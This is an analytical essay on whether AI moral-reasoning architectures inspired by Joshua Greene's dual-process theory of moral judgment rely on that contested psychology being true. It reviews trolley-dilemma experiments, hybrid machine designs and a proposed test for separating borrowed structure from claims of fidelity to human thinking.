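# Whether machine ethics designs modelled on dual-process moral psychology need that psychology to be true

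## The dual-process theory of moral judgment and the machines modelled on it

The dual-process theory of moral judgment, developed by the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues since 2001, holds that people decide what is right and wrong in two ways. Fast intuition tends to lead them to judge an act wrong whatever good it might do, while slow deliberation tends to lead them to favour whatever does the most good overall.

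Machine ethics is the branch of AI research that tries to give computer systems some capacity for ethical judgment. Some designs combine quick verdicts learned from data with slower explicit reasoning, and their designers cite the dual-process theory as the model. Psychologists dispute much of the evidence for that theory. How much this should worry anyone who builds or buys such a machine depends on which parts of the theory its design needs.

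### Two trolley cases

Greene started from a puzzle in moral philosophy. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch case, you can hit a switch that sends the trolley onto another track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, you are standing on a footbridge over the track next to a large stranger, and the only way to save the five is to push him off, which will kill him but stop the trolley. Most people say you should hit the switch but should not push the stranger. Cases like these, in which harming one person would save several others, are called sacrificial dilemmas.

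In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (2001), the paper that launched the theory, Greene and four colleagues wrote that nearly everyone accepts the sacrifice in the switch case and rejects it in the footbridge case. Gustav Tinghög and colleagues found less agreement about the switch case in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016), where between 59 and 66 per cent of participants endorsed hitting the switch, depending on whether they had to answer quickly or wait.

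One person dies and five live in both cases, so the difference in people's answers needs explaining. One explanation, drawn from Immanuel Kant's ethics, is that pushing the stranger uses him as a means, while the person on the side track just happens to be in the way. But suppose the side track loops back towards the five, so that the trolley would still kill them if the one person's body did not stop it. Turning the trolley now uses that person as a means too, and most people still approve. Other proposed principles have also run into counterexamples.

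Greene's team set aside the philosophers' question of what would justify treating the cases differently and asked what causes people to do so. They proposed that people find the thought of pushing a man to his death more upsetting than the thought of hitting a switch, and that this emotional response turns them against pushing. The team scanned the brains of two groups of nine people as they judged 60 dilemmas. Dilemmas resembling the footbridge case produced more activity in areas that researchers then associated with emotion. Greene and colleagues called their conclusion "descriptive rather than prescriptive" and did not claim to have shown any judgment right or wrong.

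### Intuition and deliberation, utilitarian and deontological

The 2001 hypothesis was mostly about emotional disapproval of harmful acts. By the time of *Cognitive load selectively interferes with utilitarian moral judgment* (2008), Greene and colleagues also had an account of approval. They linked approval of harmful acts that maximize good consequences to controlled thinking, and disapproval of those acts to automatic emotional responses. Both claims contain terms that need some care.

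Psychologists who study reasoning and decision-making had long distinguished automatic from controlled thinking. Evans (2008) reviewed a range of such theories from separate literatures and found that they share a category of fast, automatic and unconscious processes, which they contrast with more deliberate ones. The two kinds are commonly called Type 1 and Type 2. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, summarizes Greene as using Type 1 for processes that are quick, effortless and unconscious, and Type 2 for those that are slower, effortful and conscious. "System 1" and "System 2" mean much the same thing, and people who use those names need not believe that the brain has two physically separate parts for them. The contrast is between intuition and deliberation. You recoil from pushing the stranger before you have worked anything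 out, whereas comparing five deaths with one takes a moment's thought.

In the lecture *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, Greene (2013) compared moral thinking to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode, both of which a photographer wants. He likened gut reactions to the automatic settings, which are efficient but inflexible, and conscious reasoning to manual mode, which is flexible but inefficient.

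The other pair of terms comes from philosophy. Consequentialists hold that only consequences matter. The best known are utilitarians, such as John Stuart Mill, who judge an act by its consequences for everyone's welfare. Deontologists, such as Kant, hold that people have rights and duties that limit what anyone may do, even to achieve a better outcome. Greene calls a judgment characteristically deontological if it is easy to justify by rights and duties and hard to justify by costs and benefits, and characteristically consequentialist if the reverse is true. He does not assume that ordinary people subscribe to either school.

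In this literature, a utilitarian response is one that endorses the harm that saves more people, and a deontological response is one that rejects it. These labels describe only the answer, not how someone reached it. Someone who would push the stranger may have counted the lives saved or may just not care very much about strangers, while someone who refuses may have felt an immediate aversion or may have thought for an hour about what people owe one another.

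### Four claims in one theory

The dual-process theory, as people use it, combines at least four claims, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

The theory's most basic claim, the two-process claim, is that moral judgment comes from two different kinds of mental process. The philosopher Stephen Butterfill, in the lecture notes *A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement*, counts two processes as different if the conditions that influence whether they occur, and what they output, do not completely overlap. Even this weak version of the claim is contested. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, argue that the evidence for two processes is tenuous or equivocal. Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, granted that a single system could in principle do the same computations by weighing how "personal"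 a harm is against the lives it would save, so finding two kinds of answer does not prove that there are two kinds of process.

The distinctive part of Greene's theory is the pairing claim, that intuition favours deontological answers and deliberation favours utilitarian ones. Greene named this the Central Tension Principle in a 2014 article, and Lott (2016) quotes it in full in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science*. Under the principle, deontological judgments are "preferentially supported by automatic emotional responses", and consequentialist ones by conscious reasoning. Because this is a claim about tendencies, a few quick utilitarians would not refute it. But if it is true, hurrying or distracting people should make them less utilitarian on average. Several studies have failed to find this effect, and it was not statistically significant when Rehren pooled 68 studies.

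A theorist can believe in two processes without linking them to utilitarian or deontological answers. Victor Kumar's version, which Butterfill's notes describe, has no such link. In it, a fast emotional process produces moral emotions and a slow reasoned one produces moral beliefs.

According to the sequence claim, intuition produces a response first, and deliberation may then correct it. Rehren reads Greene as explaining the trolley cases this way. The footbridge case triggers a strong Type 1 response that later Type 2 thinking rarely overrides, while the switch case triggers a weak one or none. But Greene and Young (2020), in a review of the neuroscience, describe the two kinds of process as competing, and say the emotional response tends to override the cost-benefit reasoning. Two processes competing in parallel is a different mechanism from one process correcting another's earlier output,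 and Greene's theory has been described both ways. Anyone who cites it as the model for a machine should say which mechanism they mean.

The last claim, the reliability claim, is that deliberation deserves more trust than intuition, at least on unfamiliar problems. This is a claim about how people ought to think, and it goes well beyond the modest conclusion of 2001, so it needs separate support. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* illustrates this need by pointing out that people do much of their everyday arithmetic unconsciously, which doesn't make it less rational.

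Greene argued in the 2014 article that automatic responses work well only where trial and error has shaped them, over a person's own life, a culture's history or the evolution of the species. He calls a problem unfamiliar when people have "inadequate evolutionary, cultural, or personal experience" with it. It would take a "cognitive miracle" for their instincts about such a problem to be good, so they should rely more on conscious reasoning. Greene suggests two signs that a problem is unfamiliar: it arises from recent cultural developments, or people disagree about what to do without seeming to disagree about the non-moral facts. He thinks the trolley cases are unfamiliar problems.

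Greene also concludes that psychology gives some support to consequentialism, and he needs the pairing claim as well for that step. If deliberation does not tend to produce utilitarian answers, "deliberate more about unfamiliar problems" may still be good advice, but it no longer favours either kind of answer. Lott does not dispute the pairing claim but still rejects the argument, and denies that Greene has found any way to get from cognitive science to ethics.

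Greene's response to a critic shows how the sequence claim could fail while the two-process claim survives. The psychologist Wim De Neys has argued against the view that a fast process and a slow one compete over sacrificial dilemmas. Greene (2023), in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow*, called that case compelling. If De Neys is right, the sequence claim is seriously weakened, because there is no quick first answer for slower thinking to correct. Greene still kept the two-process claim, citing studies of patients with brain damage as strong evidence that these dilemmas engage two distinct processes, one emotional and one rational. He concluded that the theory "gets much right, but needs revision".

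### Machines that follow principles, learn from examples, or do both

Suppose a robot helps an elderly man at home. He has skipped his heart pills for two days and asked the robot not to tell his daughter. Should the robot tell her?

One way to build the robot is to write down ethical principles and have the software apply them to each case. Machine ethicists call this a top-down design. The programmers might specify that the robot keeps confidences, that it prevents serious harm to health, and that the second principle takes priority when the two conflict. Duties translate fairly naturally into if-then statements, and good consequences into a score for the software to maximize, so both deontology and utilitarianism appeal to engineers. Anyone can read the principles and trace how a verdict followed from them. But somebody has to define "serious harm" in terms a computer can process, and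 rank the principles correctly for situations nobody has thought of yet.

In a bottom-up design, engineers collect thousands of situations along with people's verdicts on them, and train a model to predict the verdict on a new one. Nobody has to define serious harm, but the model picks up whatever mistakes and prejudices the verdicts contain. It also has no list of principles to inspect, and its behaviour is hard to predict in cases unlike its training examples.

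The two approaches have nearly opposite weaknesses, so it is natural to combine them. A hybrid design contains explicit moral principles or reasoning as well as judgments learned from data. There are many ways to do this, and plenty of them have nothing to do with fast and slow thinking. A learned model might only estimate how dangerous two days without the pills would be, for instance, and pass the number to a set of rules. The hybrids that matter here are the ones that put a quick learned verdict in front of slower explicit reasoning, with a controller, a component that decides whether the slow part runs at all. Set beside the theory in its first-answer-then-correction form, such a machine looks like this:

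```
PERSON    case -> intuition      -> doubt or conflict? -> deliberation       -> judgment
MACHINE   case -> learned model  -> controller         -> explicit reasoning -> verdict
```

If the person feels no doubt, or the controller detects no reason to continue, the first answer stands and the fourth step does not occur.

The likeness is real, but it covers only half of the theory. Two components of different kinds correspond to the two-process claim, and the order from left to right corresponds to the sequence claim. (An engineer who ran both components at once and weighed their outputs would have something closer to the competition that Greene and Young describe.)

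Nothing in the diagram corresponds to the pairing claim. A learned model tends to reproduce the pattern in its training verdicts. If these came from people who mostly approve of hitting the switch and mostly reject pushing the stranger, the model will tend to give a utilitarian response to the first case and a deontological response to the second, equally fast. The slow component derives its verdicts from whatever principles it is given. If the programmers have included a strict rule against using a person as a means, it will reach "don't push" by explicit reasoning, the reverse of Greene's pairing. A designer can cite Greene and build this machine without noticing that the two don't match.

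The reliability claim is missing from the diagram too, although designs tend to rely on it implicitly. The controller determines only whether the explicit reasoning runs, so someone still has to decide which verdict stands when the two components disagree. A designer who always chooses the reasoning's verdict is relying on something like the reliability claim and needs grounds for it. Greene's grounds concern human instincts and the experience that shaped them, and they don't obviously carry over to a model that engineers trained on other people's verdicts.

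If the critics are right and people do not judge in the way Greene describes, the robot still runs the same code and gives the same verdict about the pills. But the case for trusting that verdict may change. A designer who used two components because the learned model takes less computation than the reasoning has not yet lost that justification. But one who told the daughter that the robot is trustworthy because it thinks about right and wrong the way people do would need to give her another reason to trust it.

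## Finding out what a design takes from the psychology

Anyone judging one of these machines should work out what its design takes from the dual-process theory before weighing the evidence for or against the theory. Psychologists have produced a great deal of that evidence, but all of it is irrelevant to some machines.

Designers can use a psychological theory in two ways. In functional borrowing, they take an arrangement of parts from the theory because it may work well in a machine. In a fidelity claim, they claim that a design is sound, or human-like, because it matches how people think. With the pill robot, the designer who wanted to save computation was borrowing, and the one who reassured the daughter was making a fidelity claim.

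Aeroplanes and birds both fly, by entirely different mechanisms. Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, use this old comparison to separate functional designs, which only reproduce what a natural system does, from structural ones, whose builders also try to copy how it does it. An aeroplane is none the worse for being functional, though nobody could learn how birds fly by taking one apart. Donvito and Lieto treat the two kinds as ends of a continuum, because a complete structural copy is out of reach. (They repeat a remark of Rosenblueth and Wiener's, that the best model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one.)

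Many designs are faithful to the psychology in some parts and purely functional in others. The framework in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) allows purely functional components where the inner workings are not central to the system's purpose. A designer who claims fidelity ought to say which parts the claim covers.

### Where an idea came from and what justifies it

In 1941 the Swiss engineer George de Mestral got the idea for Velcro from burrs that had stuck to his dog. If he had misunderstood how burrs cling to fur, the fastener would have held just as well, and his customers would have had the same reason to buy it.

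In 1938, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, which is how somebody came to an idea, from the context of justification, which is the reasons for accepting it. The burrs that inspired Velcro belong to its discovery, and tests of how much weight it holds belong to its justification. Writers can easily confuse the two when describing fast-and-slow machines. If a paper describes a theory of the mind, says that it inspired the architecture and moves straight on to the architecture, readers can't tell whether the designers also meant the theory as a reason to accept any of their claims.

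Some designers state explicitly what they take from the psychology. In *SOMA* (2026), a fast model monitors a slow model's reasoning as it unfolds and sends judgments to a controller. The design is inspired by research on how people monitor their own thinking, where signals such as confidence or a sense of conflict can determine whether they keep deliberating. *SOMA* calls its relation to this research a "functional analogy". The design would be hard to describe as a copy of Greene's theory, because in the sequence claim slow thinking corrects fast thinking, whereas here the fast model supervises the slow one.

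Reichenbach's distinction doesn't always hold, because an idea's origin can be a reason to favour it. If people handle moral problems well, and use two processes to do it, then a two-process arrangement has worked at least once. But this argument has premises about people that could be false, and a designer who relies on it should state it explicitly.

### Five ways to use a theory

A designer might cite a psychological theory for any of five purposes. The least demanding is to credit the theory as the source of an idea, as *SOMA* does. If a theory cited this way turns out to be false, we can't conclude anything about the machine from that.

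A more ambitious designer cites the theory as a reason to expect good performance. Booch, Fabiano and colleagues (2020), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, give the clearest version. They list capabilities that people have and that AI systems of the time lacked, "ethics reasoning" among them. They propose to look for the causes of these capabilities in theories of human thinking, mainly Daniel Kahneman's, and to build the causes into machines. They conjecture that the machines may then acquire some of the same capabilities. (SOFAI, the architecture that Bergamaschi Ganapini (2021) describes in a paper with the same main title, rests on a similar hope.)

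This argument needs the theory to be true, or close to it, because a cause that people don't have can't explain what they can do. Booch and colleagues also call System 1 and System 2 "metaphors", and Kahneman himself called them "fictitious characters", according to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026). This is awkward because engineers can build a mechanism into a machine, but it is less clear how they would build in a metaphor. To their credit, Booch and colleagues leave Greene's pairing claim open, and one of their research questions is whether ethical theories are tied to either system at all.

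If the theory is false, this reason for optimism disappears, but the design may still work, because false theories have guided a lot of successful engineering. In 1824 Sadi Carnot worked out what limits the efficiency of a steam engine while treating heat as an indestructible fluid. Navigators can still find their position by treating the stars as lights on a sphere that turns around the Earth. The brain inspired artificial neural networks, which work extremely well, although researchers have long doubted that brains learn by anything like the method engineers use to train the networks.

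People remember the false theories that led to something useful, but doctors also bled their patients for centuries because of a false theory about the balance of fluids in the body. Sailors trust the celestial sphere, though it is false too, because they have checked that it predicts where the stars will appear. Before anyone has checked, a false theory gives no reason to expect either success or failure. Sometimes one part of the theory is true and explains all of its success, as with the apparent positions of the stars, and then the designer should name that part and give the evidence for it. Otherwise, a designer whose theory turns out to be false has only an untested arrangement of parts, like any other designer starting out.

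A designer may have other reasons to favor the arrangement. In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) start from the fact that any finite agent has limited resources, so it has to trade off how many beings it takes into account against how thoroughly it works out what will happen to them. They conclude that aligning AI systems morally depends on how much capacity for moral reasoning the systems have and where they use it, rather than on direct imitation of human judgments. A designer could argue from there, without relying on Greene's theory, that a machine should save its slow reasoning for the cases that need it.

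The third purpose is to predict what people would say about a case. A false theory may do little damage here, because it can be wrong about mechanisms and still predict the answers correctly. If most people reject pushing the stranger for reasons that have nothing to do with fast and slow thinking, a model trained on their answers will still predict that they reject it. A false theory becomes a problem when the designer relies on it to go beyond the data. For example, the machine might forecast fewer utilitarian responses whenever people have to answer in a hurry, although several studies have failed to find that effect.

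A designer who offers the theory as evidence that the machine is human-like depends more on the theory being true. The designer argues that the machine judges as people do because both use two processes. If people don't judge that way, the machine's match with the theory is no evidence that it resembles a person.

Donvito and Lieto have a way to put a number on this sort of resemblance. They list the mechanisms that a theory posits and weight them so that the weights add up to 1. A machine scores 1 for each mechanism it implements and 0 for each one it lacks, and the weighted total is its structural score, S. They then calculate

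(1 − S) / (S + 0.01)

and count a result below 1 as a sign of high structural plausibility. They apply this to models of analogy and metaphor, but the arithmetic works for the pill robot too. Three of the four claims in the dual-process theory concern mechanisms. The robot implements the two-process claim and the sequence claim and lacks the pairing claim. With equal weights, S is about 0.67 and the result is about 0.49, which looks good. But the pairing claim is what makes Greene's theory distinctive, so someone might reasonably give it a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each. Then S falls to 0.4 and the result rises to about 1.46, which looks bad.

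So the verdict depends on a judgment about what matters most in the theory, and even a perfect score would show only that the machine matches the theory. Donvito and Lieto guard against this by scoring every system on constraints from more than one theory. They also compare each system's errors and response times with people's, a check that doesn't assume any theory is true.

Finally, a designer may cite the theory to justify letting one part, usually the slow one, overrule the other when they disagree. Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich, two leading dual-process theorists, would not support this. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, they list equating Type 2 (slow) thinking with correct answers as one of the fallacies about their theory. The rule is arbitrary unless the favoured part is more reliable or the designer has another reason to favour it.

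*Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (Yaacov, 2025) proposes a slow deliberative system that would train faster models for use when there is no time to deliberate. The slow system has authority as the teacher, and Yaacov's defence of this does not depend on Greene's psychology. The defence is mostly moral. Yaacov argues that anyone who faces a real dilemma and has time to think is obliged to look for considerations they have missed, since these may change their view of what the problem is. The one empirical point is that structured discussions of healthcare cases have brought such considerations to light.

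A design's verdicts can depend heavily on how it ranks its norms. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 98 trolley-style problems for training and testing AI agents. In one, the agent can let five people die, hit a switch so that three others die instead, or save the five by pushing one bystander to their death. The designers define a norm against personally harming anyone, which they base on people's aversion to direct harm, and a norm against deaths in general. The higher-ranked norm gets a weight of 200 and the other gets a weight of 1. With the personal-harm norm on top, hitting the switch scores about 0.997 out of 1 and pushing scores 0.004. With the ranking reversed, hitting the switch scores 0.40 and pushing scores 0.80. Psychology suggested one of the norms, but whether hitting the switch or pushing scores higher depends on a ranking the designers chose.

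Parts of the theory could be true even if others are false. The philosopher Guy Kahane pointed out in *On the Wrong Track* (2012) that even the pairing claim consists of two empirical claims: that automatic processes generate deontological judgments, and that controlled processes generate utilitarian judgments. If all moral judgments were automatic, the first could still be true while the second was false. Evidence for one does not necessarily support the other, so a designer who relies on both needs evidence for both.

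### Faithful at what level?

A fidelity claim can be true of what a machine does but false of how it does it. The vision scientist David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that a full explanation of any information-processing system covers what it computes and why, what procedure it uses, and what hardware it runs on. One of his examples was a cash register, which computes the sum of the prices. Its procedure might be to add the digits from right to left and carry the tens, and its hardware might be gears or electronics. A shop assistant who adds the prices the same way with a pencil matches the register in both what it computes and its procedure, while one who counts on their fingers matches it only in what it computes.

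Two machines could both agree with most people on every trolley case anyone has written, even if one gets its answer from a single network and the other makes a quick judgment and then deliberates about it. Both would match people in what they compute. Only the machine that deliberates could also match the human procedure as Greene describes it, and neither would have hardware anything like a brain. The two-process claim and the sequence claim are about procedure, while the pairing claim connects procedure to output. The reliability claim is about which answers deserve trust, so it does not belong to any of Marr's levels.

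Designers go wrong when they use evidence at one level to support a claim at another. A machine can agree with human verdicts at a high rate without reaching them as people do, and building it with two components doesn't show that it will agree with those verdicts. Greene uses brain scans, which are evidence about human hardware, to support a claim about human procedure, but the scans aren't evidence about a machine's procedure.

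Looking more closely at procedure can also show that the two systems the designer meant to copy are not separate. In *Clarifying System 1 & 2 through the Common Model of Cognition*, Conway-Smith and West (2023) tried to locate both systems in the Common Model, a consensus account of the parts that human cognition needs, such as working memory and procedural memory. They found that both systems would need working memory, which theorists usually reserve for System 2. System 2 would also depend on System 1's procedural knowledge, and either system could involve effort. They concluded that the two sets of traits form a spectrum, and asked whether the two systems are "an ontology or a convenient epistemology", which roughly means two real things in the mind or a convenient way to describe it. If they are right, a machine with two separate components follows a different procedure from people, even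 if it reaches the same judgment as they do in every case.

### The removal test

The quickest way to find out how much a design depends on psychology is to delete the psychology and see what is left. Call this the removal test. It has four steps:

1. Write out the case for the design as a list of premises and conclusions.
2. Mark every premise about how people think, including those without a citation.
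3. Delete a marked premise and check which conclusions still follow from the others.
4. For any conclusion that no longer follows, look for another premise that would support it, and ask what evidence there is for that one.

A conclusion that fails the test may still be true, since all it has lost is one of its supports.

*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (Passamonti, 2024) is a good essay to practise on because it relies openly on psychology. Passamonti argues that machines that learn their moral principles from data cannot be moral agents, and doesn't propose a machine. But the argument requires Passamonti to specify what moral reasoning in a machine would consist of, and that specification comes from the dual-process literature.

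Passamonti compares the dual-process model with the social intuitionist model, in which intuition drives moral judgment and reasoning has a limited role. He gives three reasons for preferring the dual-process model for machines: Greene ties it to deontology and consequentialism, empirical studies "confirm the validity" of it, and it focuses on reasoning and does not rely on intuitions. The third reason is mistaken, since half of Greene's theory is about intuition. For the empirical studies, Passamonti cites page 510 of a 2010 article by Joseph Paxton and Greene, but the article begins on page 511, according to both Passamonti's reference list and Greene's own list of publications.

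The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Studies confirm that people make moral judgments in the way the dual-process model describes.
2. In that model, moral reasoning means checking a judgment for consistency with one's other moral commitments.
3. So a machine that reasons about morality as people do must answer the question "Does action *x* have moral property *P*?", subject to the constraint that *x* is consistent with all its prior commitments.
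4. Nobody can guarantee in advance that a machine which learned its principles from data will finish answering.
5. A moral agent must be able to reach a decision in every situation.
6. So these machines cannot replicate human-like moral reasoning, and they are not moral agents.

The premise about guarantees comes from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will finish or run forever.

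The constraint still holds without the premise that studies confirm the model. It comes from Paxton and Greene's definition of moral reasoning, although Passamonti presents it as something the dual-process model imposes. They define moral reasoning as conscious mental activity in which someone evaluates a moral judgment for its consistency with their other moral commitments. This definition is not an experimental finding, and it doesn't specify which process comes first or which answers reasoning favours. Even if every study of trolley cases turned out to be worthless, a programmer could still make a machine check each new action against its commitments, and defend this on the grounds that nobody can rely on a machine that contradicts itself.

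The constraint survives the test but may still be a bad one. Passamonti imagines a military drone with commitments to destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. When civilians gather around the target, striking it seems to violate the commitment about collateral damage, and aborting seems to violate the one about destroying targets. Read strictly, the constraint forbids both, which is a problem psychologists can't fix.

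The conclusion that these machines are not moral agents is also as strong or as weak as it was before, because it rests on the premises about guarantees and about what an agent must be able to do. Those premises can be disputed on grounds from computer science and philosophy. For example, Turing's proof rules out a checker that works for every program, but engineers can still write particular programs that are certain to finish. They could make the drone abort if it hasn't decided within ten seconds.

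Without the deleted premise, the claim about human-like moral reasoning loses support, because Passamonti cannot show that machines are unable to replicate the way people reason without a premise about how people reason. The test also shows that these studies would have been the wrong ones to cite even if they were conclusive. Passamonti needs evidence that people check their moral judgments against their earlier commitments, and evidence that trolley cases engage two kinds of process does not show that.

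The drone example contains another psychological premise, but without a citation. Passamonti writes that a human operator in such an ambiguous situation would always decide on a new action, even if the decision were to carry on as before. Without this premise, the contrast between people and machines weakens again, because a human operator might also fail to decide in time.

The argument does not depend on the link to deontology and consequentialism, even though that link appears among the reasons for choosing the model. Passamonti recommends the question about *x* and *P* partly because it works whatever ethical theory one adopts.

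### Papers that ask less of psychology

Other writers borrow the vocabulary of fast and slow thinking but explicitly decline to rely on the psychology. In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2025) discuss whether AI agents that learn by trial and error can have intentions. They compare agents that look up a learned action to System 1, and agents that plan ahead to System 2. They review the disputes in psychology and warn that algorithms with these characteristics "do not gain any additional scientific validity from psychology". They think the distinction is useful only to the extent that it improves the machine.

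One of the disputes they describe is also a practical problem for engineers. If deliberation starts only when something detects a problem with the intuitive answer, some analytic process must already be running to detect it. Some psychologists have therefore proposed a shallow monitor that is always on, with deeper processing as an option. Psychologists have to infer from experiments whether people have such a monitor, whereas an engineer can build a controller and read its logs. Ashton and Franklin make the same general point, that computer scientists have more control over an algorithm's decisions, and more insight into them, than psychologists have with people.

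In *AI Mental Models*, Anthony (2026) tested such a division of labour by training a small neural network to predict how people respond to the 64 classic syllogisms, arguments such as "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C". People's answers vary, so the target for each syllogism was the share of people who gave each of nine responses. The network had two pathways, called intuition and deliberation. On syllogisms not used in training, the deliberation pathway's predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with people's answers, compared with 0.73 for the intuition pathway.

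Anthony treats the names as "architectural labels" and wisely does not assume that the better fit shows dual-process theory at work in the network. Anthony made the intuition pathway weak on purpose, giving it 165 adjustable parameters and the deliberation pathway 470. The two pathways also run separately, so deliberation has no first answer to correct. An ordinary, undivided network scored 0.71, and the deliberation pathway's lead over it was not statistically significant, though the ordinary network needed 2,505 parameters and the two pathways together had 635. All of these results would stand if psychologists abandoned dual-process theory or Anthony renamed the pathways.

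### How AI writers report the theory's standing

Someone who knows the theory only from AI papers may not realize that it is disputed. Two book-length surveys from October 2026 give very different impressions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a guide to AI models that make quick decisions, reports three criticisms. One critic argues that the evidence fits a single system with continuously varying properties just as well. Others object that the supposed marks of each system don't always occur together, since a process can be fast yet deliberate, or that intuitive and deliberate judgments both follow rules and differ only in which rules they follow. Roitman then adopts the terms as a "conceptual analogy" and says the guide does not claim that neural networks implement human dual-process cognition. The guide's classification of models by speed and output would be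 unaffected if the psychology were removed.

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, wrote their textbook for a graduate course. Their short introduction to moral psychology states that neuroimaging evidence supports dual-process theory, cites Greene's 2001 study of 18 people, and mentions no dispute. It also describes two different mechanisms in consecutive sentences. In one, explicit reasons often follow straight after fast intuitions. In the next, fast emotional processes compete with slower reasoning. A student who wanted to build a machine from this description would not know whether to connect the parts in series or in parallel.

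Little in the rest of that chapter depends on the passage, since the chapter is about how language models behave. The same kind of sentence does more harm when it is used to justify a machine's design. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents the pairing claim as an established explanation of people's moral judgments. A designer who copied that into a proposal would be relying on one of the most contested parts of the theory. They would not learn this from Roitman's more careful account, which includes criticisms about fast and slow thinking in general but not about the link to utilitarian and deontological answers.

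## Checking the claim that deliberation makes people more utilitarian

The pairing claim is about cause and effect, so brain scans can't settle it. They reveal only correlations, as Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* explains. To find out whether deliberation makes people more utilitarian, psychologists have to change how much people deliberate and see whether their answers change.

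### Four ways to change how much people deliberate

One way to check the claim is to give participants only a few seconds to answer. A comparison group either takes as long as it likes or has to wait before answering. If the dual-process theory is right, the hurried group should give fewer utilitarian responses, because it has less time to deliberate.

In cognitive load studies, people have time to deliberate, but they must remember something, such as a pattern of dots or a long number, while they consider a dilemma. This uses up working memory, which deliberation needs and intuition mostly doesn't, so the theory again predicts fewer utilitarian responses. It predicts the same for depletion studies, in which the experimenter tires or stresses people before they judge anything. Among the depletion studies Rehren lists, one team kept 26 people awake for 53 hours, and another had participants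 exercise hard on a stationary bike.

The fourth method, induction, usually encourages people to reflect instead. The experimenter either tells them to think carefully or first gives them puzzles that reward careful thought. The theory predicts that this will make their responses more utilitarian.

### Greene's load experiment

Greene's team reported the best-known load experiment in *Cognitive load selectively interferes with utilitarian moral judgment*. The 82 participants read dilemmas that appeared on a screen one character at a time while digits scrolled underneath. In the load condition, they also had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. According to Quinlan and Cohen, the team predicted that load would make utilitarian judgments slower, less frequent or both.

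Cognitive load slowed utilitarian judgments by about three-quarters of a second on average, but did not make them less frequent. It did not slow deontological judgments. The paper's title is accurate if "interferes with" means "slows down", but someone who read only the title could easily think that distracted people gave fewer utilitarian answers.

The delay fits the theory that people reach utilitarian answers by an effortful process, since a distraction might slow that process without changing the answer when nobody sets a deadline. But response times are hard to interpret. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* cites evidence that they often reflect how torn someone is, whether or not they deliberated. For example, utilitarian answers to the footbridge case are slow, but they are also rare, and in dilemmas that split people evenly, Jonathan Baron and colleagues found no difference in speed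 between the two answers. Being torn doesn't explain why load would slow only utilitarian judgments, so the 2008 result is still modest evidence for the theory, though not evidence that deliberating changes anyone's answer.

### Hurrying people

Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, did find a change in the answers. They gave ten dilemmas to 67 psychology students at the University of Basel. After reading each dilemma, half the students had at most eight seconds to answer, and the other half had to wait three minutes before answering. In three of the dilemmas, someone would have to harm a person directly as a means of saving others, for instance by throwing a passenger out of an overloaded lifeboat. On these, the hurried students gave the deontological response 52 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for those who waited. On the other seven, the two groups did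 not differ significantly.

The theory predicts this, because time should matter most where the emotional response is strongest. Suter and Hertwig got almost the same result without time limits when they asked some of another 80 students to answer quickly and intuitively and the others to deliberate. The figures were 50 and 32 per cent respectively.

They also ran a third condition, in which 34 students spent three minutes on a distraction and then had to answer intuitively. These students gave the deontological response 31 per cent of the time, the same as the students who had deliberated for three minutes. Suter and Hertwig suggest that unconscious thought can also control the first gut response. If so, people may need time but not deliberation to become more utilitarian. The result is awkward for the theory because the pairing claim is about deliberation.

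A much larger experiment found no overall effect. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States answered four dilemmas. One group had to answer each dilemma within 35 seconds, and the other had to wait at least 35 seconds before answering. The hurried group gave utilitarian responses 48.6 per cent of the time and the delayed group 45.3 per cent. The difference is the opposite of what the theory predicts, and it was not statistically significant, so chance alone could easily have produced it.

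Hurrying people made them more utilitarian in the footbridge case, where the theory most clearly predicts the opposite. In the hurried group, 25 per cent would push the stranger, against 15 per cent of the delayed group. In the lifeboat case, the difference went the way the theory predicts, with 46 per cent of the hurried group choosing the utilitarian option against 51 per cent of the delayed group, but whether that difference is significant depends on the analysis.

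The larger study's 35-second limit included the time needed to read the dilemma. Suter and Hertwig's students took about 27 seconds to read theirs before the eight seconds began, so the two deadlines may have been about equally tight. A bigger weakness is how the larger study checked that its time pressure worked. In a separate session, people chose between two bowls of jellybeans, and those given only seven seconds chose the intuitive wrong answer more often (34 per cent against 18). That doesn't show that a 35-second limit stopped anyone from deliberating about a trolley dilemma.

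Del Popolo Cristaldi, Palmiotti and colleagues (2024), in *Pulling the lever in a hurry*, used a shorter deadline. They gave 25 students eight seconds to read each proposed action and say whether they would do it, and let 28 others take as long as they wanted. Both groups gave utilitarian responses to 22 per cent of the dilemmas that resembled the footbridge case. For dilemmas that resembled the switch case, the figures were 71 per cent with the deadline and 68 per cent without it. With so few participants, though, the study could reliably have detected only a large effect.

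Rosas and Aguilar-Pardo tested extreme time pressure on a much larger scale, in four online studies with a total of 2,264 people. They told some participants to think fast and gave them a deadline, and they made others wait and consider the scenario carefully. In *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020) defend the dual-process theory but list this work among the studies that did not find the pattern the theory predicts.

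### Distracting and tiring people

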